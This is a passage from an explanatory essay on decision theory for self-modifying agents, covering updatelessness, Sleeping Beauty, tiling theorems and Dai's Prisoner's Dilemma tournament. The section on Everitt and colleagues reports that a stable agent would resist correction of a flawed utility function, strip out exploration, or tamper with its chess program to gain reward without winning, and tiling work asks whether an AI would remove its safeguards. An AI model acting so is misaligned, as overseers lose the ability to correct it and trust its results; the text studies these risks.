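A commenter replied that an agent can refer to itself without a description, much as a file offset stored on a computer refers to data on that computer. The same offset on another machine refers to different data. This may explain how selfishness starts, but it doesn't make selfishness stable, because once the agent is copied, the same pointer refers to a different individual in each copy. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares such copies to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong" and so want different things, even though they would state their preferences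 in the same words.

According to Dai, an AI of the third design would turn itself into the second by freezing the values it had at the time. So self-modification can make selfishness permanent as well as prevent it, and the form of selfishness that survives depends on when the AI makes the change. If it rewrote itself before the copying, it would go on caring about both copies, but if the Left copy rewrote itself after opening its eyes, it would give itself a fixed preference for the Left copy.

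Humans have other options, because they can also judge their way of deciding by other standards. Someone might conclude that it was a mistake to let observations change his values, and try to rewind them to what they were before. If he rewound them to before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish. Or he might keep his unstable way of deciding because he values not having too alien a mind. Dai doesn't say which is right. The AI doesn't have this difficulty, because rewinding would be a loss by its present values, just as Son-of-CDT judges that it would gain nothing by moving its cut-off back.

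### Armstrong's consistency principle

Armstrong uses self-rewriting to work out how agents should choose when they don't know which copy they are. Philosophers disagree about the probabilities such an agent should assign, and he tries to do without them by asking what an earlier self would have wanted. His principle of "anthropic diachronic consistency" is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later copy won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. In support, he points out that an agent could leave money in escrow or make a public promise, and that an agent with access to its own motives or decision algorithm could rewire itself directly.

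He applies the principle to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. At each waking she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

Suppose Beauty cares only about some cause and would spend all her winnings on it. On Sunday she sees that a policy of buying will gain 2(1 − x) on tails, when she buys twice, and lose x on heads. The policy is worth

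½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she changes her decision procedure to buy whenever the price is below about 67p. If she instead treats the wakings as separate people and cares about their average welfare, the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she sets her limit at 50p. An onlooker might suppose that the first Beauty thinks tails has a probability of two thirds and the second that it has a probability of one half. In fact they agree that the coin is fair and differ only in what they value. Behaviour that looks like a difference in belief can therefore come from a difference in values, as the change-of-values reading requires.

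The principle doesn't cover selfish copies, because they have different preferences. Armstrong observes that the Monday copy might well refuse to give up one chocolate so that the Tuesday copy could have three. To deal with such agents, he adds the principle that agents who face the same possible combinations of choices and payoffs should decide alike. He suggests that selfish agents could see this as a deal that each of them would want everyone to follow.

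An agent that can modify itself may not need the exception. On Sunday, Beauty could rewrite her motives along with her decision algorithm, so that neither later copy became selfish towards the other. Armstrong nearly says this when he remarks that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will want to.

DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* rejects the demand for consistency over time. It uses Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality to deny that a person at different times is a single unified decision-maker. This puts in doubt whether the later Beauties would be at fault for choosing differently if Sunday's Beauty hadn't rewritten herself. It doesn't show that she would refrain from doing so, since she may still want to control what they do.

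### Trades and one-way transfers

An agent that freezes its values also prevents its later selves from wanting what they would otherwise have wanted. In an online discussion of the change-of-values reading, one participant compared this to brainwashing someone into agreement. The reading's defender agreed that an agent should usually respect the values of its later selves. But he thought an agent has an unusually strong case for keeping its present values when the change would come from learning which possible self it is. The present values are then a reasonable compromise among the possible later selves, and keeping them carries out trades that benefit all of those selves.

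Another participant thought such trades were only a small part of the benefit, because later selves that follow EDT are probably similar enough to make them anyway through correlated choices, as in the left-hand column of the table. Freezing the agent's values mainly adds arrangements like the one in the right-hand column, where the Left copy loses 1 unit, the Right copy gains 2, and the Left copy gets nothing in return. The participant approved of such transfers, but noted that they depend on how the earlier self weighs its later selves against each other, and that some later selves will predictably lose by them. The right-hand column can look like either a trade or a transfer, depending on when one judges it. While its eyes are shut, each copy expects 1 unit instead of half a unit and could accept the arrangement as a trade, but once the Left copy opens its eyes, it sees only a loss.

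Freezing values can also affect which later selves exist. A disposition to pay the driver makes it more likely that a hitchhiker will reach the city, but it isn't obvious that the one who arrives cares how likely that was.

The defender doubted that an agent should generally give up much to prevent changes in its values, because its choices may be linked to those of past and future copies in complicated ways. He was more confident that it should do so when its values are about to change at random into one of two sets. Suppose an agent values art and joy equally, but tomorrow it will value only one of them, with an even chance of each. It will then choose between a project that yields 10 units of the one it values and a project that yields 8 units of both. If its values change, it will choose the 10 units. By its present values the other project is worth 16, so it should give up as many as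 6 units to keep those values. An evidential agent couldn't rely on correlation to get the same result, because only one later self will exist, and that self will know which one it values.

Suppose instead that copying produced one successor of each kind, and each chose its own project. If both successors were evidential, they would not need the change. Each would expect 16 units of what it valued if both chose the mixed project, and 10 if both chose their favourites. An agent that trusted its successors to see their choices as linked would have no reason to give up anything to keep its values fixed.

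## Theorems on when an agent has no wish to rewrite itself

An agent that trusts its later selves to choose well has no reason to rewrite them. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another, which may be its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on which modifications are possible. An agent that could change only the colour of its casing would meet it very easily. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it does not want later versions of itself to lose it. Demski and colleagues want to know whether an AI system would keep its safeguards if it could remove them, and they hope eventually to apply the same mathematics to people deciding whether to trust such a system.

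Early work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. Such an agent therefore can't approve a successor on the grounds that the successor will act only on proofs in the same system. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The theorems below are about agents that maximise expected utility.

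### Environments that cannot read the agent's code

The simplest case leaves out predictors. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that chooses, at each step, both an act in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step onwards. The agent then receives a new percept from the environment, and the new policy determines the next act and policy. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of a policy, and its later self does whatever is best by that function.

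Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. Because every step of delay has the same discount, the agent's preferences don't reverse just because time passes, as they do for a person who plans to start saving but always wants one more small indulgence first.

Whether the agent changes itself depends on how it values the change. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose that, by its current utility function, the agent now averages 0.5 per move and would average only 0.1 once it stopped caring how it played. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a steady 0.5 per move is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

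| Kind of agent | How it values the future | Leave itself alone | Make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have by then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change would affect its play | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent to it, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent has a reason not to make it, because it would then get 0.5 for the present move, which its old policy still chooses, and only 0.9 for all later moves combined.

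The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, every policy it later installs will also choose optimally by the original utility function, whatever percepts arrive. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy picks the best available pair of an act and a next policy. For a given act, the next percept has the same probabilities whether the agent installs the original policy or some other candidate, because nothing outside the agent responds to its internals. After each percept, the original policy does at least as well as the candidate. If the candidate would do worse after even one percept, installing it has a lower expected value, since the agent gives every percept some positive probability, so a policy that picks the best pair would not install it. The next policy must therefore choose optimally too, and the same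 reasoning applies at the step after that.

The agent may still rewrite itself when the change doesn't affect the outcomes it cares about, for instance to run faster while behaving the same way. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proved a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. An agent could still have followed a different optimal policy that made harmful changes. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, but only along histories that can occur, so an installed policy might still act badly in situations it will never reach.

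Everitt and colleagues call the assumption that percepts don't depend on self-modification mainly technical, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. But the assumption also excludes predictors that scan the agent. If an agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and a predictor scans it at 8, the agent's chance of finding a million dollars at 9 depends on what it installed, even if its outward acts at 7 would have been the same whatever it installed. No belief that the model allows can represent this dependence. The model can represent a lender who judges the agent by whether it repaid earlier loans, because percepts may depend on past acts. The agent would then have an ordinary reason to keep repaying.

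A realistic agent takes each percept into account before choosing, so it is updateful. The theorem therefore describes a large class of environments in which an updateful agent gains nothing by becoming anything else, for the same reason as in the umbrella example.

This stability isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers got the utility function wrong. It may also remove any part of itself that explores or learns new values, if that part lowers its expected utility by its present standards. Nor does the theorem rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to receive high rewards without winning. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adds that the 2016 analysis takes the evaluation of outcomes as given. Its own results concern a different problem, which is that no general procedure can reliably check whether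 a proposed rewrite is an improvement unless the evaluations and proposals are restricted.

### Taking the modifications out of a policy

Demski and colleagues let expected utility depend on the agent's whole policy, so their model has room for predictors. To find a policy's effective policy, as described earlier, they replace each self-modifying act with a pretence and write in the responses that it would have forced. Take an agent that can rewire itself on Monday, before the mugger tosses her coin, and that has this policy:

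- On Monday, rewire yourself so that you will pay on heads.
- On heads, refuse.

Its effective policy is:

- On Monday, pretend to rewire yourself.
- On heads, pay.

If the new list had still contained self-modifying acts, the procedure would have continued until none were left. The effective policy, written eff(π), is well defined only if the response to an observation does not depend on which of two conflicting modifications happens first, no chain of modifications loops forever, and every modification is certain to work.

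Let p be the agent's prior, meaning the fixed beliefs by which an updateless agent judges everything, and let V(π) be the expected utility of having policy π according to p. The fairness assumption then becomes:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then V(π₁) = V(π₂)

Theorem 1 is about an agent that chooses a whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest V, as in UDT 1.1, Wei Dai's corrected version of updateless decision theory. Under the fairness assumption, such an agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. To prove this, let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no modifications, so removing them again changes nothing, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, so by fairness V(π) = V(eff(π)). For every self-modifying policy, there is therefore an equally good policy that doesn't modify the agent.

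An updateful agent can't use this argument on Monday. It agrees that pretending to rewire itself and then paying would be worth as much as rewiring itself, but it can't count on itself to pay once it has seen heads.

The proof requires only a single, fixed ranking of whole policies that places π and eff(π) equally high. The ranking need not come from sensible beliefs or from any particular view of what the agent controls. The same proof applies to Son-of-CDT, even though it remains open to blackmail by anyone who has its original code. An agent with an unshakeable belief that every coin lands heads would refuse to pay the mugger and would be just as stable. So proving that an agent is stable in this sense does not show whether it chooses well.

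Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem for another reason. When one calculation settles every response in advance, there is no second decision-maker for the first to trust. Real agents have to think further when a situation arises. Demski and colleagues therefore adopt what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that a theorem about trust should allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do.

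### Choosing one response at a time

Dai's original version of the theory, UDT 1.0, comes closer to this. When it observes o, the agent picks the act a that maximises

V(a) = E_p[u | my response to o is a]

where u is its utility. It still judges by the prior p, without updating on o, but it leaves its responses to other observations open and treats them as things to be uncertain about. This can go badly wrong. In an example from Demski and colleagues, someone asks the agent to press a red button or a green one, erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is now its second try, and asks again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. It knows these terms throughout.

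Suppose the agent assigns probability g to pressing green on the other try, and doesn't regard its choice on one try as evidence about the other. Pressing green is then worth $10 × g and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − g), so it presses green only if g is above one third. If g is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. The agent makes the same calculation on both tries, presses red twice and gets $5, so it was right to think it would probably press red. If the two tries had looked identical to it, it would have had to choose one response for both, and it would have pressed green.

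Suppose the agent can also, on its first try, press green and rewire itself to press green on the second try. This is worth $10, while the best it can expect without rewiring is $4. So it wants to change itself, even though it is already updateless.

People may get stuck in a similar way. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* recounts the psychiatrist George Ainslie's suggestion that willpower is a bargain between a person's selves at different times, which holds only as long as she predicts she will keep it. Someone who has often given in to temptation expects to do so again, so she hedges against her own weakness and stops making commitments.

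A theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such traps. Theorem 2 excludes them by assuming Policy Coordination, which says that if an alternative policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of the alternative policy's responses, taken singly, must also look at least as good to the agent as its actual response. The button-presser violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but green looks worse on each try.

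Given fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying act. If, on observing o, it strictly preferred such an act to everything else it could do, its actual policy π would contain that act. By fairness, eff(π) is as good overall as π, so by Policy Coordination the response to o in eff(π) must look at least as good as the self-modifying act. But that response involves no modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

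Demski and colleagues judge this proof harshly. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that its separate choices never turn out badly for it, and nothing about how the agent makes decisions supports that assumption.

### Trusting a choice before making it

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about what the agent knows of its own reasoning. Suppose that on observing o it could perform a self-modifying act m, which would force the response r to some other observation. The theorem has five assumptions:

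1. Limited Self-Modification. Each self-modifying act changes exactly one response, to an observation other than the present one, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness. Performing m is worth exactly as much as pretending to perform it, supposing that the agent would respond with r anyway.
3. Faith in Joint Argmax. Consider the best combination of an act now and a response later. If the agent supposes only that it will give whichever later response belongs to that combination, without knowing which response this is, it still expects at least the full value of the combination. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for whichever option gives the highest value.)
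4. Action Coordination. The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is the one that belongs to the best combination.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is certain that each of its responses will be whichever looks best by UDT 1.0's rule, though it may not know which one that is.

V(a, b) is the expected utility of doing a now and responding with b later, and m′ is the pretended version of m. J stands for "whichever later response belongs to the best combination", and S for "whichever later response looks best by itself". J and S are descriptions, and the agent may not know which responses fit them. Every maximum over a includes only acts that don't modify the agent.

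The proof goes down the first column of the table below. If each line is at least as large as the one above it, performing m can't be worth more than the best act that leaves the agent alone. The last two columns apply the same chain of inequalities to two agents that do want to rewire themselves, the button-presser with g = 0.2 and an updateful agent that could rewire itself on Monday to pay the mugger.

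| Expected utility | Compared with the line above | Buttons | Mugging, updateful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(m) | | $10 | $45 |
| V(m′, r) | Equal, by Fine-Grained Fairness | $10 | $45 |
| max over a of V(a, r) | At least as large, because m′ is one of the acts compared | $10 | $45 |
| max over a and b of V(a, b) | At least as large, because r is one of the responses compared | $10 | $45 |
| max over a of V(a, J) | At least as large, by Faith in Joint Argmax | $10 | $45 |
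| max over a of V(a, S) | Equal, by Action Coordination | **$4** | $45 |
| max over a of V(a) | Equal, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure | $4 | **$0** |

With the buttons, the chain fails at Action Coordination. Pressing green is part of the best combination, but the agent thinks there is only a 20% chance that green is what looks best by itself on the other try. In the mugging, it fails on the last line. Paying is the best response to heads according to Monday's beliefs, but the agent knows that when it sees heads it will judge by different beliefs and refuse.

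An updateless agent facing the mugging gets $45 on every line. It doesn't need to rewrite itself on Monday because it knows that if the coin lands heads, it will do whatever looks best from Monday's point of view. It doesn't have to work out in advance what that will be, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle at least in part.

Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption Demski and colleagues find hardest to defend. They compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the button-presser thought there was a 10% chance that it would miscalculate the best combination and end up with nothing. Its V(a, J) would then be $9 instead of $10, and it might rewire itself to gain the missing dollar. Most agents that have to think before they act presumably have some doubt of this kind. The assumption also requires the agent to form expectations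 about its own expectations, and the known ways of doing this without contradiction need more computation than any real machine could perform.

Demski and colleagues expect that someone will be able to relax the limit of one changed response per modification. But they think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because no agent can find out from experience, in finite time, how a permanent change to itself turns out.

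An appendix to the paper proves a variant with a stricter coordination assumption, that learning how it would respond to one observation would never change which response the agent thinks best for another. The button example violates this whatever the agent believes, because the best button to press, red or green, is whichever one its other self presses. Under the more permissive main version, an agent certain that its other self would press green could satisfy all five assumptions, and pressing green would then be worth $10 with or without the rewiring.

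### Must a stable agent be updateless?

All three theorems about updateless agents show that an updateless agent has no strict preference for changing. They do not address the converse, that only updateless agents are stable. Without further conditions, the converse is false, because the realistic agent in the 2016 model is both updateful and stable.

The table helps explain how both can be true. The lines down to and including the one with J don't depend on how the later self will actually choose. Updatelessness matters on the last line, where the agent must be sure that its later self will do what looks best by the earlier beliefs. An updateful later self will also do this whenever the branches don't interact, so it satisfies the last line too. A proof that stable agents must be updateless would therefore need extra premises about the problems the agent expects to meet and the policies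 it can install, such as those in the argument from self-modification.

Being updateless isn't enough for stability either, as the button-presser shows. The theorems rule out only a strict preference for rewriting, so an updateless agent might still replace its way of choosing with a stored table of the same responses. It would lose nothing by its prior, but its successor would no longer choose by UDT 1.0 or any other rule that compares options.

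### Later versions

In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, asks what happens to Theorem 3 when the agent's faith in its later choices is slightly misplaced. Suppose it values V(a, J) at up to ε less than the best combination is worth. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the steps after it are exact equalities, so the error passes straight through to the end:

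V(m) ≤ max over a of V(a) + ε

The agent that feared a 10% chance of miscalculating could therefore gain at most $1 by rewiring itself, provided the other assumptions held. If Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure are also only approximately true, their errors add to ε.

Ed then considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns the reward for each combination. Under some further conditions, the average gain it expects from modifying itself tends to zero. But an average can tend to zero even if occasional errors never stop, and if rewriting is permanent, one error is enough to change the agent for good. For example, an agent that wrongly wanted to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would have wanted to in only 11 of the first 1,024 rounds, about 1%, and the proportion would keep falling.

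The further conditions are also demanding. In one version of the result, the agent's response to one observation must carry no information about its response to the other, and one act must be best whatever the other response is. The button example fails the second requirement. Ed's alternative is for the agent to commit to trying every combination infinitely often, but more and more rarely. This requires no irreversible modification, since the agent can learn what m is worth by pretending to perform m and giving the response r voluntarily. Exploring in this way solves the button example, because an agent that keeps trying green with green will discover that it pays $10. However, Everitt and colleagues had warned that exploring usually lowers expected utility, so an agent may want to rewrite itself to stop. The commitment to explore would then need its own stability proof.

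Demski, writing as abramdemski (2025), has taken up the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's suggestion to improve the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. Demski reports that his own first sketch of a proof was wrong. The button example suggests why communication might help. If the agent could leave itself a truthful note of what it pressed on the first try, the best response to a note reading "green" would be to press green, since red would earn nothing. The agent would foresee this, press green on the first try, and get $10 without rewiring anything.

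This work led to another paper, *Communication & Trust*, which Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) calls an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat self-modifying acts as a special class whose effects the agent knows and can rely on. In the new paper, any act may disrupt the agent's own computation, and the agent has to estimate the probability of this. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, describes an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case to begin with, but "already difficult".

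## Costs, unreliable changes and environments that reward particular code

The argument from self-modification assumes that rewriting oneself is free and always works, that every policy is available, and that only behaviour affects payoffs. If these assumptions fail, an agent may put off the change, make only part of it, or become something other than an updateless agent.

### What the change costs

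Suppose an agent gives probability m to meeting the mugger at some time after its change, and the change costs c. If the predictor is perfect and the agent loses nothing elsewhere, it should rewrite itself when

m × $45 > c

If the change costs $1, m has to be above 1/45, or about 2.2%. When the stakes are larger, a much smaller chance is enough. A causal agent gains $979,000 if, before the predictor scans it, it installs code that takes only box B. It should therefore pay $1 for that change if the chance of meeting the predictor is above about one in a million. One general rewrite covers both problems for a single cost, so the agent should add up its expected gains from all such problems and compare the total with c.

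An agent that foresees no such problem expects no gain from the change, so any cost is enough to deter it. Arbital makes the same qualification when it claims that a causal AI would immediately adopt another theory "if it anticipated facing any Newcomblike problems". An agent that has never imagined the mugging may still suspect that somebody will predict it from its code, and that suspicion can justify the change. An agent without that suspicion stays updateful and doesn't want to change. If the mugger then turns up, the agent refuses to pay, and by its own earlier beliefs it made no mistake in leaving itself unmodified.

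Someone who wants the agent's money can make such problems common. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a game with two boxes. A predictor puts a $1 debt in the box she expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. Because the boxes hold $2 in total, a causal agent will expect at least one of them to be worth $1 or more, whatever it believes about her forecast. It therefore agrees to play, and loses a dollar every round. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues against CDT with two scenarios in which a causal agent voluntarily loses money. But a causal agent that foresaw 200 rounds of Casper's game, against a predictor who would read its code afresh, would pay up to $200 to become an agent that declines to play.

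A cost can make it better to wait, which was never true when rewriting was free. Suppose m is 10% and the change costs $1. Changing now is worth $4.50 − $1 = $3.50. If the agent were sure of a warning before the predictor examined it and tossed the coin, it could pay the dollar only when it needed to, and waiting would be worth 10% × $44 = $4.40. If warnings are not certain, the agent should wait when they come in more than about 80% of cases. An agent that waits still becomes updateless, but relative to its later beliefs, which include whatever it has learned in the meantime.

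### Changes that may not work

A change might fail outright and leave the agent as it was, in which case the agent can try again if it notices. If the change succeeds with probability r, the expected gain falls to r × m × $45, so an agent with an even chance of success needs twice the probability of meeting the mugger for the change to be worth the same amount. A failure that does damage is a stronger reason not to try. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000 adds $1 to the expected cost.

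Or the change might take hold but leave the successor prone to lapses. Say it pays the mugger 99% of the time and otherwise goes back to choosing by its updated beliefs. What that is worth before the toss depends on how the predictor treats an agent that isn't certain to pay:

| On tails, the predictor gives the $100 | Value of a successor that pays 99% of the time |
|---|---|
| With a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying | $44.55 |
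| If the agent would probably pay | $45.05 |
| Only if the agent would certainly pay | −$4.95 |

With the strictest predictor, a nearly reliable commitment is worse than none, because the successor usually pays on heads and never collects on tails. The successor is updateless about the mugging except when it lapses. Judged from the moment of modification, it would still gain by removing the lapses in the first and third cases, so one change isn't enough. (In the second case it would do better to lapse more often, as long as it still paid more than half the time.)

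### Changes that nobody can check

Some commitments help only if other people know about them. In the card game, Alice cut her average loss from 50 cents to 25 by visibly committing to hide her card. Suppose she makes the same commitment but Bob can't see it. He still takes every hidden card to be high, so she now loses a full dollar every time. If Bob learns of the commitment with probability v, her average loss is

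v × $0.25 + (1 − v) × $1

which is below 50 cents only if v is above two thirds. An Alice who commits in secret is just as updateless as one who commits in public, but she has made herself worse off, and if she foresees this she won't do it.

Showing someone the agent's code may not be enough, because they also need some assurance that the agent runs it. An agent that can't give that assurance has a causal reason to change only because of predictors who can detect the change in another way, such as by watching it play many games.

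### A limited choice of changes

Many agents can fix only a few of their later choices. Schwarz describes someone who binds himself to take one box in Newcomb's problem, so that his later self carries out the plan like an automaton, without deliberating. He is then updateless about that choice but as updateful as before about everything else, including a counterfactual mugging later that day.

A commitment may also expire. Suppose an agent can bind itself only until Wednesday. It is updateless until then, but if a mugger who knows this tosses her coin on Monday and doesn't ask for the money until Thursday, the agent gains nothing from its commitment.

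The only alternative to updating may also be too crude. Suppose the agent can either stay as it is or become something that ignores its observations, pays every mugger and carries an umbrella every day. In the earlier example, always carrying the umbrella was worth −1 and following the forecast was worth −0.7, so the change would lose 0.3 a day. At a dollar per unit of utility, the $45 gained from one mugging would cover that loss for 150 days. Whether the agent would accept the change depends on how often it expects muggers and rain. The successor would be inflexible rather than updateless in the sense used so far.

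### Environments that respond to the code

Premise 4, that payoffs depend only on behaviour, fails when agents are punished for the code they run. Arbital gives the example of a being who hits causal agents on the head with a sledgehammer, whatever they choose. A causal agent that can rewrite itself before she arrives has a reason to stop being causal, but no reason to become updateless in particular, because any code she doesn't recognise as causal would protect it, even code that makes all the same choices by another method.

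In Casper's "mind police" version, a powerful predictor destroys every agent she judges to be using some decision theory X. Since X can be any theory, no theory is safe in every environment. If X is updateless decision theory, an updateless agent that expects to encounter her will want to make itself updateful.

The agent has to weigh such beings against the muggers. Suppose it thinks it has a 1% chance of meeting the mugger, which makes becoming updateless worth $0.45, but it also suspects that someone fines updateless agents $1,000. It should stay updateful if the chance of the fine is above 0.045%. Someone who fined updateful agents would give it a reason to become updateless, and if the agent has no reason to think either fine is more likely, the two cancel out.

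Another of Arbital's examples is less obviously about code. A $20 bill is lying in the street. Two days ago, a predictor would have bombed an orphanage if she had predicted that the logical decision theorist's algorithm would pick up the bill. She has no such rule about causal agents. The logical decision theorist leaves the bill alone, and a causal agent takes it and thinks the other superstitious. If the predictor considers only what that one algorithm would do and ignores its successors, the logical decision theorist would gain $20 by temporarily replacing itself with a causal agent.

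### Dai's tournament

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a more natural-looking case in which a timeless agent seems to gain by turning itself into a causal one. A host has built two AIs that run timeless decision theory and can't modify themselves. One's goal is paperclips and the other's is staples. An entrant designs a third AI, and the host's AIs read its source code. The host then draws two of the three at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either which AI it faces. If both cooperate, each gets 5; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

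Suppose the entrant submits a causal AI, which will defect. Each of the host's AIs, if drawn, has an even chance of facing the other one and an even chance of facing the causal AI. It treats its own choice as settling what the other timeless AI does, so it compares

- cooperating: ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5
- defecting: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

and cooperates. The causal AI gets 6 whenever the host draws it. Had the entrant submitted a timeless AI, all three would have cooperated and it would have got 5. The entrant therefore does best to submit the causal AI, whichever theory the entrant follows. Dai added that a timeless agent playing for itself, and able to rewrite itself, would turn itself into something that defects. The host's AIs can't modify themselves, so its decision to do so doesn't imply that they do the same.

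Causal agents can keep their advantage even when there are many of them. Consider a large population that pairs off at random, where a share x of the agents are causal and nobody can identify them. A timeless agent expects 5 × (1 − x) from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates as long as x is below 80%. In that range, causal agents average 1 more than timeless ones. If x is above 80%, everyone defects and gets 1.

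Yudkowsky replied that he had not claimed his theory was stable for problems like the tournament. He had required that payoffs depend on the decision an agent makes and not on the algorithm behind it. But the host's AIs respond to how the third player's decision depends on theirs. A timeless player that reasoned that it should defect would probably find that the AIs had reasoned the same way, and would get 1, while a causal player that defects gets 6.

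He also questioned whether the host's AIs would cooperate. They could adopt a policy of defecting if anyone submits a causal AI. The entrant would then get 1 by submitting a causal AI and 5 by submitting a timeless one, and so would submit the timeless one. Carrying out this threat would lower the payoff of each of the host's AIs from 2.5 to 1, but they would never need to carry it out if it worked. Dai granted that the game then has at least two equilibria, and asked how anyone was to choose between them. A timeless entrant could answer the threat by resolving to submit a causal AI regardless. Each side wants the other to take its policy as given, and the order in which they physically move doesn't settle whose policy is taken as given. Yudkowsky called the question of who acts first an open problem, and thought it was the real gap the tournament had exposed in his theory.

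His other argument was that a causal AI in this game is like a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard sometimes wins, but that doesn't make it more rational than the players it beats. And whoever submits it does so because of how they expect the timeless AIs to respond, so it isn't clear that the cardboard's move comes first. This is a fair point about a designer who calculates, but it doesn't help against an agent that is causal by accident, because threats can't deter an accident. Another participant imagined a child born with a random mutation that makes him a causal agent among timeless neighbours, and asked what would keep the number of such children small.

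In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai still counted these questions among problems that nobody has definitively solved, and said that most of those problems are wide open. According to one reply, the result is an example of the familiar advantage you have when others think their choices are linked to yours and you know they aren't. Another reply compares the result to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Any sensible driver swerves for a rock, so the rock does better than any sensible driver could against an equal. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory. He was puzzled that an agent with a decision theory, the causal one, seems to have a good reason not to become more like an updateless agent.

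The tournament weakens the argument from self-modification less than it weakens the idea that every agent would converge on logical decision theory. If the host's AIs are going to cooperate anyway, "defect" is the best policy by the entrant's beliefs before the game, and an agent that installs it behaves as the argument predicts. But this means the best policy need not be the cooperative one. It is more likely to be cooperative when the players want the same thing. If all three AIs wanted paperclips, a pair that cooperated would produce 10 and a pair in which one defected only 6, so the entrant would have no reason to submit a defector. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* tries to separate the problems that decision theory can settle, including those with shared goals, from those that it can't. In the discussion there, its writer concedes that nobody has a viable approach to the rest of game theory.

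### Whether real agents would commit themselves

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, doubts that real agents would make one complete commitment even if the practical premises held. He accepts that the argument works for an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to everything and maximises expected value. But he thinks real agents are more like bundles of heuristics that survived some selection process, and that such a process is very unlikely to produce complete updatelessness. It does produce local versions, such as people's desire to punish wrongdoers even when nobody gains by it.

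He also doubts that a present state of mind can determine what to do in every future situation. For example, a board game player may plan a move and then discover that the rules forbid it, and the plan doesn't determine what to do instead.

Soto's own model has a small agent that recommends policies and a large one that carries them out. The small agent learns too, but much more slowly. It might recommend paying the mugger for a long time and then stop. If the mugger returns every week for a year with the same coin flip, and the small agent gives up after ten weeks, the loss on heads is $100 instead of $520. If the predictor foresees this and, on tails, pays out for only those ten weeks, the arrangement is worth $450 before the toss instead of $2,340. Soto thinks no agent can escape this trade-off between updating and not updating.

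Computer scientists who work on logical decision theory tend to expect the opposite. Arbital reports their view that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep a theory like CDT for more than 500 milliseconds, because its output would conflict with its own code. Casper argues similarly that an agent using any even minimally useful decision theory will recognise the theory's mistakes when it applies the theory to the choice of whether to keep using it, so such flaws tend not to survive into successors. His example is an evidential agent that would switch to CDT before facing the smoking lesion. That works only if the switch isn't itself evidence of the lesion, and the example of the robots that couldn't learn their own tastes shows how it could be such evidence. Casper also sees no special reason to expect an AI system to always follow one coherent set of principles.

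The 500-millisecond claim is plausible for a program that explicitly calculates expected utilities, can read and edit the code that does so, and expects to meet predictors. It is much less plausible for a system that decides through many learned habits, which may have no single rule to inspect or replace. But if such a system foresaw losing $979,000 to one of those habits, it would have a strong reason to fix that habit. It could do this repeatedly without choosing a policy for its whole future. If it fixed how it responds to muggers on Monday and how it responds to blackmailers on Friday, it would from then on treat muggers according to Monday's beliefs and blackmailers according to Friday's, and keep updating about everything else.

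## Agents that learn by computing

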